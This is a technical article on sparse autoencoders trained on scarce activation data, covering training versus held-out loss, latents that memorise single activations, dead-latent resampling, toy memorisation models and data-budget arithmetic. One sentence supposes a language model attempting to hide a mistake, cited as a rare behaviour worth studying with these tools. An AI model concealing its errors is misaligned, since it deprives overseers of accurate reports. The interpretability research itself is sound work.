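# Training loss and held-out loss in sparse autoencoders fitted to limited activation data

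## What a sparse autoencoder is fitted to, and the two losses

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one. At each layer, a language model turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector of numbers called an activation. An image model does the same for each patch of a picture. The SAE takes in one activation and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction matches a feature, which is a direction the larger network uses to represent something, such as French text or the mention of a dog. When activations are scarce, some directions may match only accidents of the sample, and a researcher who counts and labels them will mistake properties of the sample for features of the network.

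Superposition is the reason for using a dictionary. A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions overlap and few of them are present at once, but a single neuron may then respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs on the model's 512-neuron layer, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions.

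SAEs were still widely used in late 2026. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 400 in one public collection, Gemma Scope. But in October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that single neurons are mostly understandable without any dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), of Anthropic's fellowship programme, found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) disputes the view that neurons are already clean, after measuring 23 open models and finding that larger models need more neurons on each token, though a smaller share of their total.

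### The autoencoder and its loss

Write $x$ for an activation and $m$ for the size of the dictionary, usually many times the number of dimensions in $x$. The SAE has $m$ hidden units, its latents, and works in two steps:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b.$$

The encoder, on the left, subtracts an offset $b$, multiplies by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $c$ for each latent. The ReLU then sets every negative result to zero. With suitable biases, most latents are zero, and the few that aren't are active on this activation. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each column of $D$ by the value of its latent, sums the results and adds $b$ back. The columns of $D$ are the dictionary.

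Training adjusts all these weights to lower the average, over the training activations, of

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} |z_i|.$$

The squared error pushes the reconstruction towards the original. The second term, the L1 penalty, penalises latent activity with weight $\lambda$, so using a direction lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty. Every column of $D$ must have length 1, because otherwise training could halve all the latent values and double all the columns, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

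A small example shows the tradeoff between reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. Let the activation be $x = (3,\ 4.5)$, with no offset, and let the dictionary hold the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, which the encoder also uses as its weights. Multiplying the activation by these weights gives 3, 4.5 and 5.4. Adding biases of −3.2, −4.6 and −0.4 gives −0.2, −0.1 and 5, and the ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. The reconstruction is $5 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (3,\ 4)$, which has a squared error of 0.25. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the loss is $0.25 + 0.2 \times 5 = 1.25$. Using the other two directions instead, with values of 3 and 4.5, would reproduce the activation exactly but give a higher loss of $0.2 \times 7.5 = 1.5$.

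Later designs mostly change how latents switch off. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents on each activation and needs no L1 penalty. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch, so $k$ is the average number of latents per activation and some activations can use more than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size.

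### Four numbers that describe a fitted SAE

Squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers divide it by the error they would get from always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$. The result is the unexplained variance,

$$U = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|_2^2},$$

which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than the mean. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, report it as "normalized MSE"; many other papers give the explained variance, $1-U$. If activations in the toy case lay at an average squared distance of 25 from their mean, an average squared error of 0.25 would amount to an unexplained variance of 0.01.

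That figure is hard to interpret without L0, the average number of latents active on one activation, because an SAE can reconstruct an activation more closely by using more latents. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) fitted dictionaries of about 32,000 latents to one layer of the language model Llama-3.1 8B. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 32 left 32% of the variance unexplained. A JumpReLU SAE left 24%, but its L0 had settled at about 100. They rightly decline to rank the two designs on that comparison.

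Neither number measures whether the missing part of the activation mattered to the network. To test this, researchers run the network with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. Loss recovered converts the network's prediction loss to a percentage, which is 100% if the network predicts as well as before and 0% if it predicts as badly as it does with zeros in place of the activation. Using zeros harms prediction so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, with 16 million latents, recovers 98.2%. Yet with this SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power.

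The researcher chooses the number of latents, $m$, before training starts, but some latents are dead, meaning that they never fire over a stated number of activations. Gao and colleagues set that number at 10 million tokens. They saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE with countermeasures. So $m$ can be much larger than the number of live latents. An SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents had about 12 million live ones. Even the number of live latents is not the number of features, since several latents may overlap.

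### What the leftover error is made of

In the toy case, half a unit of the second coordinate went unexplained. Calling such unexplained parts "noise" would group together sources of error that respond quite differently to more data.

Part of the leftover may be variation peculiar to the sample. A particular token may happen to have a slightly large second coordinate, and another collection of text would have produced other deviations. Features can also occur together by accident. If every sentence about ships in the sample comes from the same novel, the subject always occurs with the novelist's style. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always co-occur. More data does remove this kind of noise if the data is varied, because individual deviations average out and ships appear in other books.

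Another part may be interference from many weak features. Suppose the network stores the values $f_j$ of its features along directions $w_j$ of length 1. A readout along the direction of feature $i$ then gives, in the formula that Zhao uses for superposition,

$$\langle w_i, x\rangle = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j.$$

The sum is cross-talk, to which every other feature present contributes in proportion to its overlap with $w_i$. If a hundred weak features are present and the SAE can use only 32 latents, most of the hundred end up in the error. Collecting more activations doesn't remove these contributions from any individual activation, because they are part of what the network computed. More data does help indirectly, because training can average over the cross-talk when it estimates the direction of a strong feature, and a weak feature that occurs often enough may get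 its own latent in a larger dictionary.

The rest is structure that an SAE cannot express, even with more data, because it can only add together a few straight directions. Shi and colleagues describe work in which days of the week and months appear to lie on circles inside a language model, though whether those circles are basic or arise from simpler features squeezed together is still disputed. An SAE can cover a circle with several latents, each roughly right for one stretch of it, but it has no single latent for position on the circle.

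Fits to real SAEs suggest that a substantial part of the loss would remain however much data was used. Gao and colleagues found that their curves for GPT-4 fitted much better with an added constant, an unexplained variance of about 0.09 that no increase in computing power would remove. They suggest two possible causes, unstructured noise in the activations or structure of some other kind. Koriagin and colleagues extrapolated to an unlimited dictionary and unlimited data at an L0 of 32, and 24% of the variance was still unexplained. With the number of active latents held fixed, that remainder presumably includes a good deal of interference as well as inexpressible structure, and the fit gives no way to separate the two.

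### Training loss, held-out loss and the gap

A single loss figure mixes all of this together. Two figures allow a partial separation. Let $\theta$ stand for the finished weights of the SAE, $S$ for the training activations and $H$ for a set of activations that influenced neither the weights nor any choice made during training. Then

$$L_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\|x-\hat{x}_\theta\|_2^2, \qquad L_H = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H}\|x-\hat{x}_\theta\|_2^2, \qquad \text{gap} = L_H - L_S.$$

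$L_S$ is the training loss and $L_H$ is the held-out loss. Both are computed with the same frozen weights and leave out the sparsity penalty. Dividing both by the same variance puts them on the scale of unexplained variance. The average that a training program prints as it runs can't be used as $L_S$, because it includes errors from earlier, worse versions of the SAE.

The condition on $H$ is strict. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) centres its activations with the mean of the training images alone, so the test images don't affect even that small step. *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which uses SAEs to build image classifiers out of nameable concepts, chooses the learning rate and the sparsity coefficient by the reconstruction error on a validation set. That is sensible practice, but the chosen SAE's validation error is no longer a held-out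 loss in the sense used here, because it was used to select that SAE.

The gap is useful because interference and inexpressible structure raise both losses by roughly the same amount, so they mostly cancel in the subtraction. Accidents of the training sample don't cancel, because an SAE that has fitted them does better on $S$ than on $H$. For example, two SAEs might both have an unexplained variance of 0.16 on held-out activations, while the first has 0.15 on training activations and the second has 0.05. More activations of the same kind would do little for the first SAE and probably a lot for the second. The cancellation fails when the dictionary is large enough to store the particular mixtures of weak features that occur in the training activations. Interference stored this way is another accident of the sample, and it widens the gap.

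For most of the short history of SAEs, almost no one had to worry about a gap between training loss and held-out loss. Researchers had billions of activations for the large SAEs, enough for single-pass training, which uses each activation once. The error on each new batch before the update is then an error on unseen data, so the training loss closely follows the held-out loss. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations, nearly 2 million for each of the 4,096 latents they studied most closely. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for 16 million latents, about 2,500 per latent.

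Bricken and colleagues knew that overfitting was a danger. They had turned to SAEs partly because standard dictionary-learning methods had given them "significant issues with overfitting", and they reported that more data made the learned features look sharper. They also searched for an equivalent of the test loss that would show whether an SAE was working, but found nothing that satisfied them. Held-out reconstruction error is easy to compute, but it does not measure whether a latent is interpretable, which was what they wanted to know. Researchers had already raised the concern about fitting noise in 2022, yet in October 2026 *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* still described the amount of data an SAE needs as an unexplored question.

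Many people who want to use SAEs do not have billions of activations. Someone studying a rare behaviour, such as a model's attempts to hide a mistake, may have only a few hundred transcripts that contain it, and neighbouring tokens in a transcript are far from independent. With a very large model, activations are hard to produce and store. Producing them requires running the model, and Koriagin and colleagues put the storage for a large training set at several terabytes, which is a strong reason to keep a smaller set and go through it repeatedly. Data is scarcer in specialised domains. The aircraft SAE had 8,192 latents and went through its training images 100 times, and *Concepts from Representations* made 200 passes over each of its datasets.

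Activation data is also limited for scientific models such as weather models, because the record of past weather is fixed. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), the researchers measured their activation data in years of weather, tracked validation error as they trained on more years, and chose to use each year only once. This protects against repeatedly fitting the same accidental patterns, but it may have given dead latents no chance to recover before the run ended. That could explain why a larger dictionary brought no measurable improvement in validation error in their sparsest SAEs.

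## How noise becomes a learned direction

An SAE's loss has no term that distinguishes features from accidents of the sample. Training changes a latent's direction, or starts using a new latent, whenever this lowers the average loss over the training activations. When there are few activations, fitting a single unusual one can lower the average enough for training to give it its own latent. This data-point latent stores the activation, or the part of it that the other latents miss, and responds to little else. A latent that matches a real feature can also absorb noise, because its direction shifts towards whatever else was present in the few activations that contained the feature.

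### When one activation is worth a latent

Suppose an SAE has a spare latent, and its other latents leave a residual $r = x - \hat{x}$ on one training activation. Point the spare latent's direction along $r$ and let it take the value $v$ on this activation. With everything else fixed, the part of the loss that depends on $v$ is

$$(\|r\| - v)^2 + \lambda v.$$

This is smallest at $v = \|r\| - \lambda/2$, where it equals $\lambda\|r\| - \lambda^2/4$. Leaving the residual alone costs $\|r\|^2$, so the saving is

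$$\|r\|^2 - \lambda\|r\| + \lambda^2/4 = (\|r\| - \lambda/2)^2.$$

Storing the residual in a new latent therefore lowers the loss if the residual is longer than $\lambda/2$. Otherwise, the best value for the latent is zero. In the example with $x = (3,\ 4.5)$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the residual has length 0.5, five times the threshold of 0.1. A new latent along it, with a value of 0.4, would reduce the loss from 1.25 to 1.09.

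Noise easily exceeds this threshold in a wide layer. Noise that moves each of $d$ coordinates by about $s$ has a total length of about $s\sqrt{d}$, which is $64s$ in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. Raising $\lambda$ until $\lambda/2$ exceeded that length would stop the autoencoder from storing the noise, but it would also zero out every real feature weaker than the noise's total length, because the penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every latent's value.

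The threshold also depends on how a program scales its loss. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the $d$ coordinates of the activation but sum the L1 penalty over the latents. Dividing the squared error by $d$ moves the threshold from $\lambda/2$ to $\lambda d/2$, or $256\lambda$ for their 512-neuron layer. A value of $\lambda$ copied from one paper into code that scales the loss differently can therefore be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

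A TopK SAE has no threshold. It can reconstruct an activation exactly if the weakest of the $k$ active latents is replaced with a spare latent that points along the error left after the removal. If the removed latent had the value that minimized reconstruction error, the new latent's value is at least as large, so it stays among the top $k$. Only the number of latents limits how often this can happen.

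That limit matters because a latent used to store one activation is not available for a feature. If we ignore the penalty, a latent for a feature of strength $a$ that occurs $f$ times in the training set reduces total squared error by about $fa^2$, while a latent for one activation reduces it by $\|r\|^2$. The residual $r$ contains all the noise as well as the unlearned feature, so if the noise is twice as long as the feature, $\|r\|^2$ is $5a^2$, and storing the activation reduces the error as much as learning a feature that occurs five times. In billions of varied activations, some unlearned feature nearly always occurs more often than that. In a few thousand, the common features are soon learned, and the rest may occur only once or twice each. This comparison shows which solution has the lower loss, but gradient descent may not find it.

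### How the latent stays silent on everything else

A latent has to switch on for its stored activation and off for the others. The encoder can do this with a long weight vector and a strongly negative bias. Let $u$ be the unit vector along the residual $r$. If the residual is roughly perpendicular to the reconstruction, the stored activation has a component of about $\|r\|$ along $u$. Another activation, at distance $R$ from the offset $b$ in a random direction, has a component along $u$ with mean zero and standard deviation $R/\sqrt{d}$.

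If the unexplained variance is 0.16, a typical residual is $0.4R$ long. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation along $u$ is $R/64$, so the stored activation lies almost 26 standard deviations out. Encoder weights of $2u$ and a bias of $-\|r\|$ give the latent a value of $2\|r\| - \|r\| = \|r\|$ on its own activation, and slightly shorter weights allow for the penalty. The latent then fires only on activations more than halfway to the stored one along $u$. That threshold is nearly 13 standard deviations out, so random activations practically never reach it. With 64 dimensions, it is only 1.6 standard deviations out, and the latent would fire on about 5% of other activations.

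Real activations concentrate in some directions and leave others almost empty, and the activations of neighbouring tokens are similar. A data-point latent in a language model will therefore probably fire on near-copies of its activation too. But the more dimensions the activations effectively occupy, the more cleanly a bias can isolate a single activation.

A data-point latent lowers the training loss but leaves the held-out loss unchanged, because it doesn't fire on new data. On the stored activation, it reduces the squared error from $\|r\|^2$ to $\lambda^2/4$. If an SAE started with an unexplained variance of 0.16 on both sets and stored 1,000 of its 10,000 training activations in this way, the unexplained variance would fall to about 0.144 on the training set and stay at 0.16 on the held-out set. Someone who watched only the held-out loss would not notice that 1,000 of the latents correspond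 to no feature.

### Stored points in other autoencoders

Solutions of this kind exist in a close relative of the SAE. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied an autoencoder that learns to remove random noise from its inputs. It has one hidden ReLU layer, no biases and no sparsity penalty. They proved that if the network has at least as many hidden units as training points, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) is mild, the loss has a local minimum where each training point is stored as a scaled copy in the weights of one hidden unit and the remaining units have zero weights. When they trained such a network on five photographs of faces, the hidden units' encoder weights contained the five faces. With 10,000 photographs, the weights captured general statistics of the images instead.

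The proof assumes that every pair of training points has a negative inner product, so the ReLU switches each unit off for every point but its own. At most $d + 1$ vectors in $d$ dimensions can satisfy this, so the theorem strictly covers only very small training sets, though Zhang and colleagues argue that similar conclusions hold more widely. In an SAE, negative biases can also switch each unit off for every point but its own.

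They also used their result to detect memorised images in large diffusion models, which concentrate hidden activity in a few units more than other images do. This test doesn't transfer to SAEs, because SAE training concentrates activity in a few latents on every input.

*Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that an autoencoder can memorise training examples without visibly higher error on new data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained deep networks on, for example, 100 points, then repeatedly fed each output back in as the next input. Most of the sequences ended at a training example, even when they started from something else. A network's function can nevertheless be arbitrarily close to a perfect copy of its input, so they conclude that memorisation in this sense does not imply overfitting. For single-layer networks with fewer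 training examples than dimensions, they also proved that every output lies in the span of the training examples (or, for nonlinear networks, in a nonlinear version of the span). This result places little restriction on SAEs, because even a small activation set usually has more activations than dimensions and so spans the whole space. Their networks also had no sparsity penalty and fitted the training examples almost exactly.

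### Real features learned at a tilt

Storing a single activation is the extreme case of a more ordinary error. Suppose a feature has direction $w$ and strength $a$, and a latent fires on $n$ training activations that contain it. Each also carries independent noise with standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ coordinates. If the latent's direction is the average of these activations, the feature's contribution stays at $aw$ while the noise shrinks to a length of about $s\sqrt{d/n}$. The noise is nearly perpendicular to $w$, so the cosine between the learned direction and the true one is

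$$\cos\theta = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + s^2 d/n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s^2 d/(a^2 n)}}.$$

The same calculation gives the squared length that the latent can reconstruct per firing, which is $a^2(1 + s^2d/(a^2n))$ on the training activations and $a^2/(1 + s^2d/(a^2n))$ on new ones, apart from terms that vanish when $d$ is large. When the noise and the feature are equally long, so that $s^2d = a^2$, the figures are:

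| Firings $n$ | Cosine with true direction | Angle | Reconstructed in training | Reconstructed on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 45° | $2.00a^2$ | $0.50a^2$ |
| 10 | 0.95 | 18° | $1.10a^2$ | $0.91a^2$ |
| 100 | 0.995 | 6° | $1.01a^2$ | $0.99a^2$ |

At $n = 1$, the latent's direction is the activation itself, including its noise, and if the encoder's bias is negative enough, the latent is a data-point latent. After ten firings, most of the noise is gone from the direction, but the latent still reconstructs about $0.2a^2$ more per firing on training data than on new data, which adds to the gap between training and held-out loss. If the noise has ten times the squared length, it takes ten times as many firings to reach the same cosine.

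For given latent values, the decoder direction that minimises the squared error is an average of what the other latents leave unexplained, weighted by the latent's value, so strong firings count for more. Treating it as a plain average is therefore a simplification, but assuming that the noise is independent between firings is more doubtful. Ten neighbouring tokens from one transcript share a topic, a writer and a format, so they may average out noise only as well as two or three independent firings would. If ships appear in only one novel in the data, the novelist's style stays in the learned direction however often ships are mentioned.

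A tilted latent is harder to recognise than a stored point because it fires on new data in roughly the right places, and a researcher who reads its strongest examples will probably label it correctly. But its direction is inaccurate, which matters when someone uses the latent to steer the network or compares it with a latent from another SAE. The tilt makes the held-out loss worse than the true direction would, though *Hiding Data Helps* (Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proved that an oversized dictionary can also fit noise in a way that lowers the loss on new data.

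### Restarting dead latents at single activations

One common training trick begins with exactly the $n = 1$ case. Latents that stop firing are wasted, so many training programs restart them, a step known as resampling. The recipe that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023 has six steps:

1. Every 25,000 training steps, up to step 100,000, list the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
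2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen activations.
3. Give each of these activations a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw one activation with these probabilities, scale it to length 1 and make it the latent's decoder direction.
5. Use the same direction for the latent's encoder weights, with a fifth of the average length among live latents, and set its bias to zero.
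6. Clear the running averages that the optimiser keeps for the changed weights.

The short encoder weights make the restarted latent fire only weakly at first, so it disturbs the others less. Squaring the loss in step 3 favours outliers, so an activation with three times the typical loss has nine times the typical chance of selection. Some outliers contain a feature that the SAE has missed, while others come from corrupted text or a damaged image.

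In the original setting, a bad starting point did little harm. The last restart came at step 100,000 of a million, and each later step used 8,192 activations that the SAE had not seen. That left over seven billion new activations to pull each restarted latent towards a direction that recurs in the data. With a small fixed set of activations, the one that seeded the latent returns on every pass and pulls the latent's direction back towards itself. Scarce data also creates more latents to restart, since Bricken and colleagues list repeated passes and too many tokens from the same text among the causes of dead latents, and they advise against repeating data at all.

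In their runs, resampling did lower the total loss and increase the number of latents that were probably interpretable. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In their simplest example, one latent responds to two features while a second latent is dead, and the gradient is zero, so training can't improve either latent. Restarting the dead latent lets training resume. They also trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama-3.1 8B and reached a lower final loss with resampling than without. That run processed about 123 million activations, so it doesn't show what resampling does with a few thousand.

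Bricken and colleagues found a separate cluster of latents that fired very rarely, on around one activation in ten million in one run. Almost none were interpretable, but they seem to be some other product of training rather than data-point latents. At that rate, a latent fires about 800 times in 8 billion activations, more than expected if it stored a single data point. A replication published with their paper found a similar cluster in which nearly all the latents shared a single encoder direction, whereas latents that stored different activations would point in different directions.

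### A small model that stores its training points

The clearest demonstration of a network switching from data points to features comes from a toy model. In January 2023 Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained a network to squeeze 10,000 features through two hidden dimensions and recover them. Each feature was zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, so about ten were present in a typical input. They then scaled every input to length 1. The network computes

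$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b),$$

and training minimises the squared difference between $x'$ and $x$. They varied the number of training points, $T$, and gave each network 50,000 updates, each computed on the whole training set. They report that the long training, the full batches and a learning rate that declined to zero all seemed to matter.

With small training sets, the columns of $W$, which show where each feature goes in the two hidden dimensions, looked like a disordered scatter. The hidden vectors of the training points were perfectly orderly. They lay at equal angles around a circle, as the corners of a regular polygon with $T$ corners. Henighan and colleagues measured how much of a hidden dimension each point has to itself with

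$$D_i = \frac{\|h_i\|^4}{\sum_j (h_i \cdot h_j)^2},$$

where the sum runs over all the training points. In this regime the value was $2/T$, an equal share of the two dimensions for each point. The network had learned where to put its training points and had ignored the features that made them up.

With large training sets, the pattern reversed. Five features formed a pentagon, and the network largely failed to represent the other 9,995. At intermediate sizes, neither the points nor the features formed a clean pattern. Test loss, averaged over four training sets of each size, rose to a peak before it fell, so over part of this range more data made the network worse on new inputs. Researchers call this rise and second fall double descent. More training enlarged the peak, and sufficiently strong weight decay removed it.

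Adam Jermyn, one of two researchers who repeated the experiment, found the same three regimes at different training-set sizes. Henighan and colleagues published his replication with their paper. His networks left the data-point regime at about 100 training points, compared with about 700 in the original, and learned features from about 20,000, compared with 5,000. His test loss in the middle regime reached 5,000, while the original peaked near 1.01. Neither Jermyn nor the original team could find the cause of these differences, though the original team suspected a difference in the training settings.

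In the second replication, *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent*, Marius Hobbhahn (2023) used 1,000 features, each ten times as likely to be present, and saw the transition at training sets a tenth of the size. He also found double descent in a network with the layout of an SAE, with separate encoder and decoder weights, two sets of biases and a ReLU on the hidden layer. The transition therefore looks robust, though its position clearly varies with the setup. Jermyn's further experiments tied the position to how often each feature occurs in the training set.

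### Repeated points

Jermyn also studied the effect of repeating the same point in a large training set. Two or three copies changed nothing. With more, the network stored the repeated point alongside real features. In one run with 30,000 training points, a point that appeared five times took one of the pentagon's five corners and displaced the feature that would have been there. When more than five points had copies, the network stored five of those points and no features.

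He explained the threshold by comparing gains. Let $N$ be the number of features, $p$ the probability that each is present and $A$ its typical size. A feature occurs about $Tp$ times, so learning it gains roughly $ATp$. A single point contains about $Np$ features, so memorising a point that appears $R$ times gains roughly $RANp$. The second gain is larger when

$$R > T/N,$$

up to a constant, and $p$ cancels. In the run just described $T/N$ was 3 and the point appeared five times. Over many runs, the boundary at larger values of $T/N$ followed $R = 0.4\,T/N$. At small values the networks needed more copies than the formula predicts.

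Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result in a different way. Their denoising autoencoder has a local minimum at which some hidden units store duplicated training points while the rest describe well-sampled groups of inputs. Activation data often contains copies, such as licence notices, web-page menus and the fixed opening of a chat prompt. Repeated passes through the whole set don't have the same effect as these copies, because they multiply $R$ and $T$ by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. Extra passes do give training more time to fit whatever lowers the training loss.

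### What carries over to a sparse autoencoder

The toy model compresses 10,000 known features into two dimensions, which creates superposition, whereas an SAE takes activations in which the features are already superposed and expands them into a larger number of latents. The toy model's hidden layer is also linear and has no sparsity penalty.

The toy model's two dimensions have room for about five directions, so every data point it stores displaces a feature. An SAE with thousands of spare latents can store points and keep its features, so the more likely harm is that false entries are added to the dictionary alongside the true ones. The bump in test loss may not appear in SAEs either. Henighan and colleagues attribute it to the unavoidable error of passing 10,000 features through two dimensions. An SAE has no such bottleneck, although its limit on active latents causes errors of its own.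 The dataset sizes at which the toy model changed regime therefore can't be used to estimate how many activations an SAE needs.

The comparison of gains carries over because it relies only on a squared error summed over a finite training set. Whether a direction describes a point or a feature depends on how often each one recurs and how much error it removes. Memorised points may be hard to detect, however. Hobbhahn could read them directly from the weights in his simplest networks, but small increases in complexity made this much harder, and he found no reliable method for the harder cases.

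### Evidence from sparse autoencoders themselves

There is little direct evidence that SAEs memorise training data, even in work from 2025 and 2026. A clear demonstration would identify latents that get nearly all their activity from one training activation and don't fire on new data. The data-budget experiments in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* can't show this because they use each selected activation only once, so no SAE trains repeatedly on a fixed set.

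The closest evidence comes from image models. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents for up to 50 passes, using one activation per image. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, test loss rose with dictionary size for two designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). The loss rose even though they stopped training early based on validation loss, and they interpret the rise as overfitting. CUB's training split has 5,994 images, or about 1.5 activations for each latent in the largest dictionary.

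That ratio makes overfitting plausible but doesn't identify the mechanism. With 32 latents active on each image, the average latent in the largest dictionary fires about 47 times per pass, far more often than a latent that had memorized a single image. But firing rates are usually so uneven that many latents may fire only a few times. If latents that memorized single training images never fired on new ones, they would have left the test loss flat. A rise suggests that some latents do fire on new images and make the reconstruction worse, for example by taking one of the 32 places from a latent that would have reconstructed the image better.

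Klotz and colleagues also edited photographs to change a single attribute, such as the pattern on a bird's belly, and checked whether the latents they had matched to that attribute responded. Larger dictionaries matched the human annotations better, but their latents tended to respond less reliably to the edits. Latents would behave this way if they were fitted to coincidences in the training images, but also if each covered only part of a real attribute, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

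The aircraft SAE in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* explained 99.78% of the variance on test images despite 100 training passes, but it may still have learned data-point latents. Its penalty is 0.01 times the average value of its 8,192 latents, not the sum, so each unit of activity adds only about 0.0000012 to the loss. With such a small penalty, an SAE can use a great many latents at once, and with enough of them it can reconstruct almost any activation, including new ones, whatever its directions stand for. The high test score rules out serious overfitting of the reconstruction as a whole, but a latent that never fires on the test images has no effect on that score.

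## How much data a dictionary needs

Before training, a researcher can use the number of activations $N$, their dimension $d$, the dictionary size $m$ and the expected L0 to check whether a set of activations is small for the planned SAE. This check gives a rough idea of which features are too rare to learn, but it can't confirm that the SAE will learn real features.

### The arithmetic

The encoder and the decoder hold $md$ weights each, so an SAE has about $2md$ parameters. (The biases add only $m + d$.) Three ratios follow:

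$$\text{activations per parameter} = \frac{N}{2md}, \qquad \text{activations per latent} = \frac{N}{m}, \qquad \text{mean firings per latent} = \frac{N \cdot L_0}{m}.$$

The ratio of activations to parameters often looks alarmingly low because it counts each activation as one item, even though an activation contains $d$ numbers. Counting those numbers separately gives $Nd/(2md) = N/(2m)$ per parameter, which doesn't depend on $d$. Activations per latent is therefore the better ratio for comparing SAEs on networks of different widths.

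The table applies this arithmetic to three runs. The first row is from 2022, when researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, trained dictionaries of up to 102,400 latents on a small language model. The second is the largest dictionary Anthropic trained in 2023, and the third is the run with the smallest data budget in a 2026 study of the language model Gemma-2-2B. The last column assumes an L0 of 32 for all three.

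| Run | Activations | Dimension | Latents | Parameters | Activations per parameter | Activations per latent | Mean firings per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | 15 million | 256 | 102,400 | 52 million | 0.29 | 146 | 4,700 |
| Bricken and colleagues | 8.2 billion | 512 | 131,072 | 134 million | 61 | 62,500 | 2 million |
| *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* | 5 million | 2,304 | 16,384 | 75 million | 0.07 | 305 | 9,800 |

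The Conjecture row assumes that the activations have 256 dimensions, which is a guess. The researchers give the storage for 15 million vectors of that size, but they describe activations from the model's 1,024-wide MLP, the part of each layer that contains its neurons. With 1,024 dimensions, the SAE would have 210 million parameters but still 146 activations per latent.

The first two dictionaries are similar in size, but Anthropic's had over 400 times as much data per latent. A dataset of 300 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each would provide 300,000 activations. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, that is about 18 activations per latent, far fewer than in any of the three runs.

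### Why the mean misleads

Even if latents fire several thousand times on average, many can fire far less often. L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing rates, and a few very active latents can supply most of it. Bricken and colleagues report that their latents typically fired on between one token in a thousand and one in a million.

Suppose the firing rates of 16,384 latents are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from one activation in a million to one in 50. The rates sum to an L0 of about 33. Over 5 million activations, a latent fires about 10,000 times on average, but the median latent fires only about 700 times, and three-quarters of the latents fall below the mean. The rarest latent fires five times, and about 1,150 latents fire fewer than ten times.

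The firing rates of a finished SAE also understate how many rare features there are, because a feature too rare to learn has no latent to count. Bricken and colleagues kept finding more and rarer features as they enlarged the dictionary, and took this as a sign that they had not found all the features of even a one-layer model. They suspected that some features in larger models are so rare that an SAE would have to train on a substantial fraction of the model's training text to learn them.

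### Ten occurrences

The average reveals little about rare features, so a more useful figure is how many times a feature must occur before a model can learn it. The best available estimate comes from the toy model that compresses 10,000 features into two hidden dimensions. Adam Jermyn asked what determines the training-set size at which this model starts to learn features, and Henighan and colleagues suggested two possibilities. The model might run out of room to store data points, because weight decay limits the size of its weights. Or each feature might have to occur several times, in different combinations, before the model can distinguish it from the others.

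Jermyn tested both explanations. Changing the weight decay did not move the transition, which counts against the first. The transition did move as the second explanation predicts when he changed the probability $p$ that a feature is present. When he plotted the results against $Tp$, the expected number of times each feature occurs in $T$ training points, the transitions lined up at roughly ten.

If the same count held for an SAE, a feature present on a fraction $f$ of activations would need

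$$Nf \geq 10, \qquad \text{or} \qquad f \geq 10/N.$$

With 5 million activations, features rarer than 2 in a million don't occur often enough to satisfy the rule. The limit is about one in 1.5 million for the Conjecture run and one in 820 million for Anthropic's, so dictionary size probably constrained Anthropic's run more than the amount of data did. The rule does not depend on the dictionary size $m$, so training a smaller dictionary will not make a rare feature learnable. It only leaves fewer spare latents to store individual activations.

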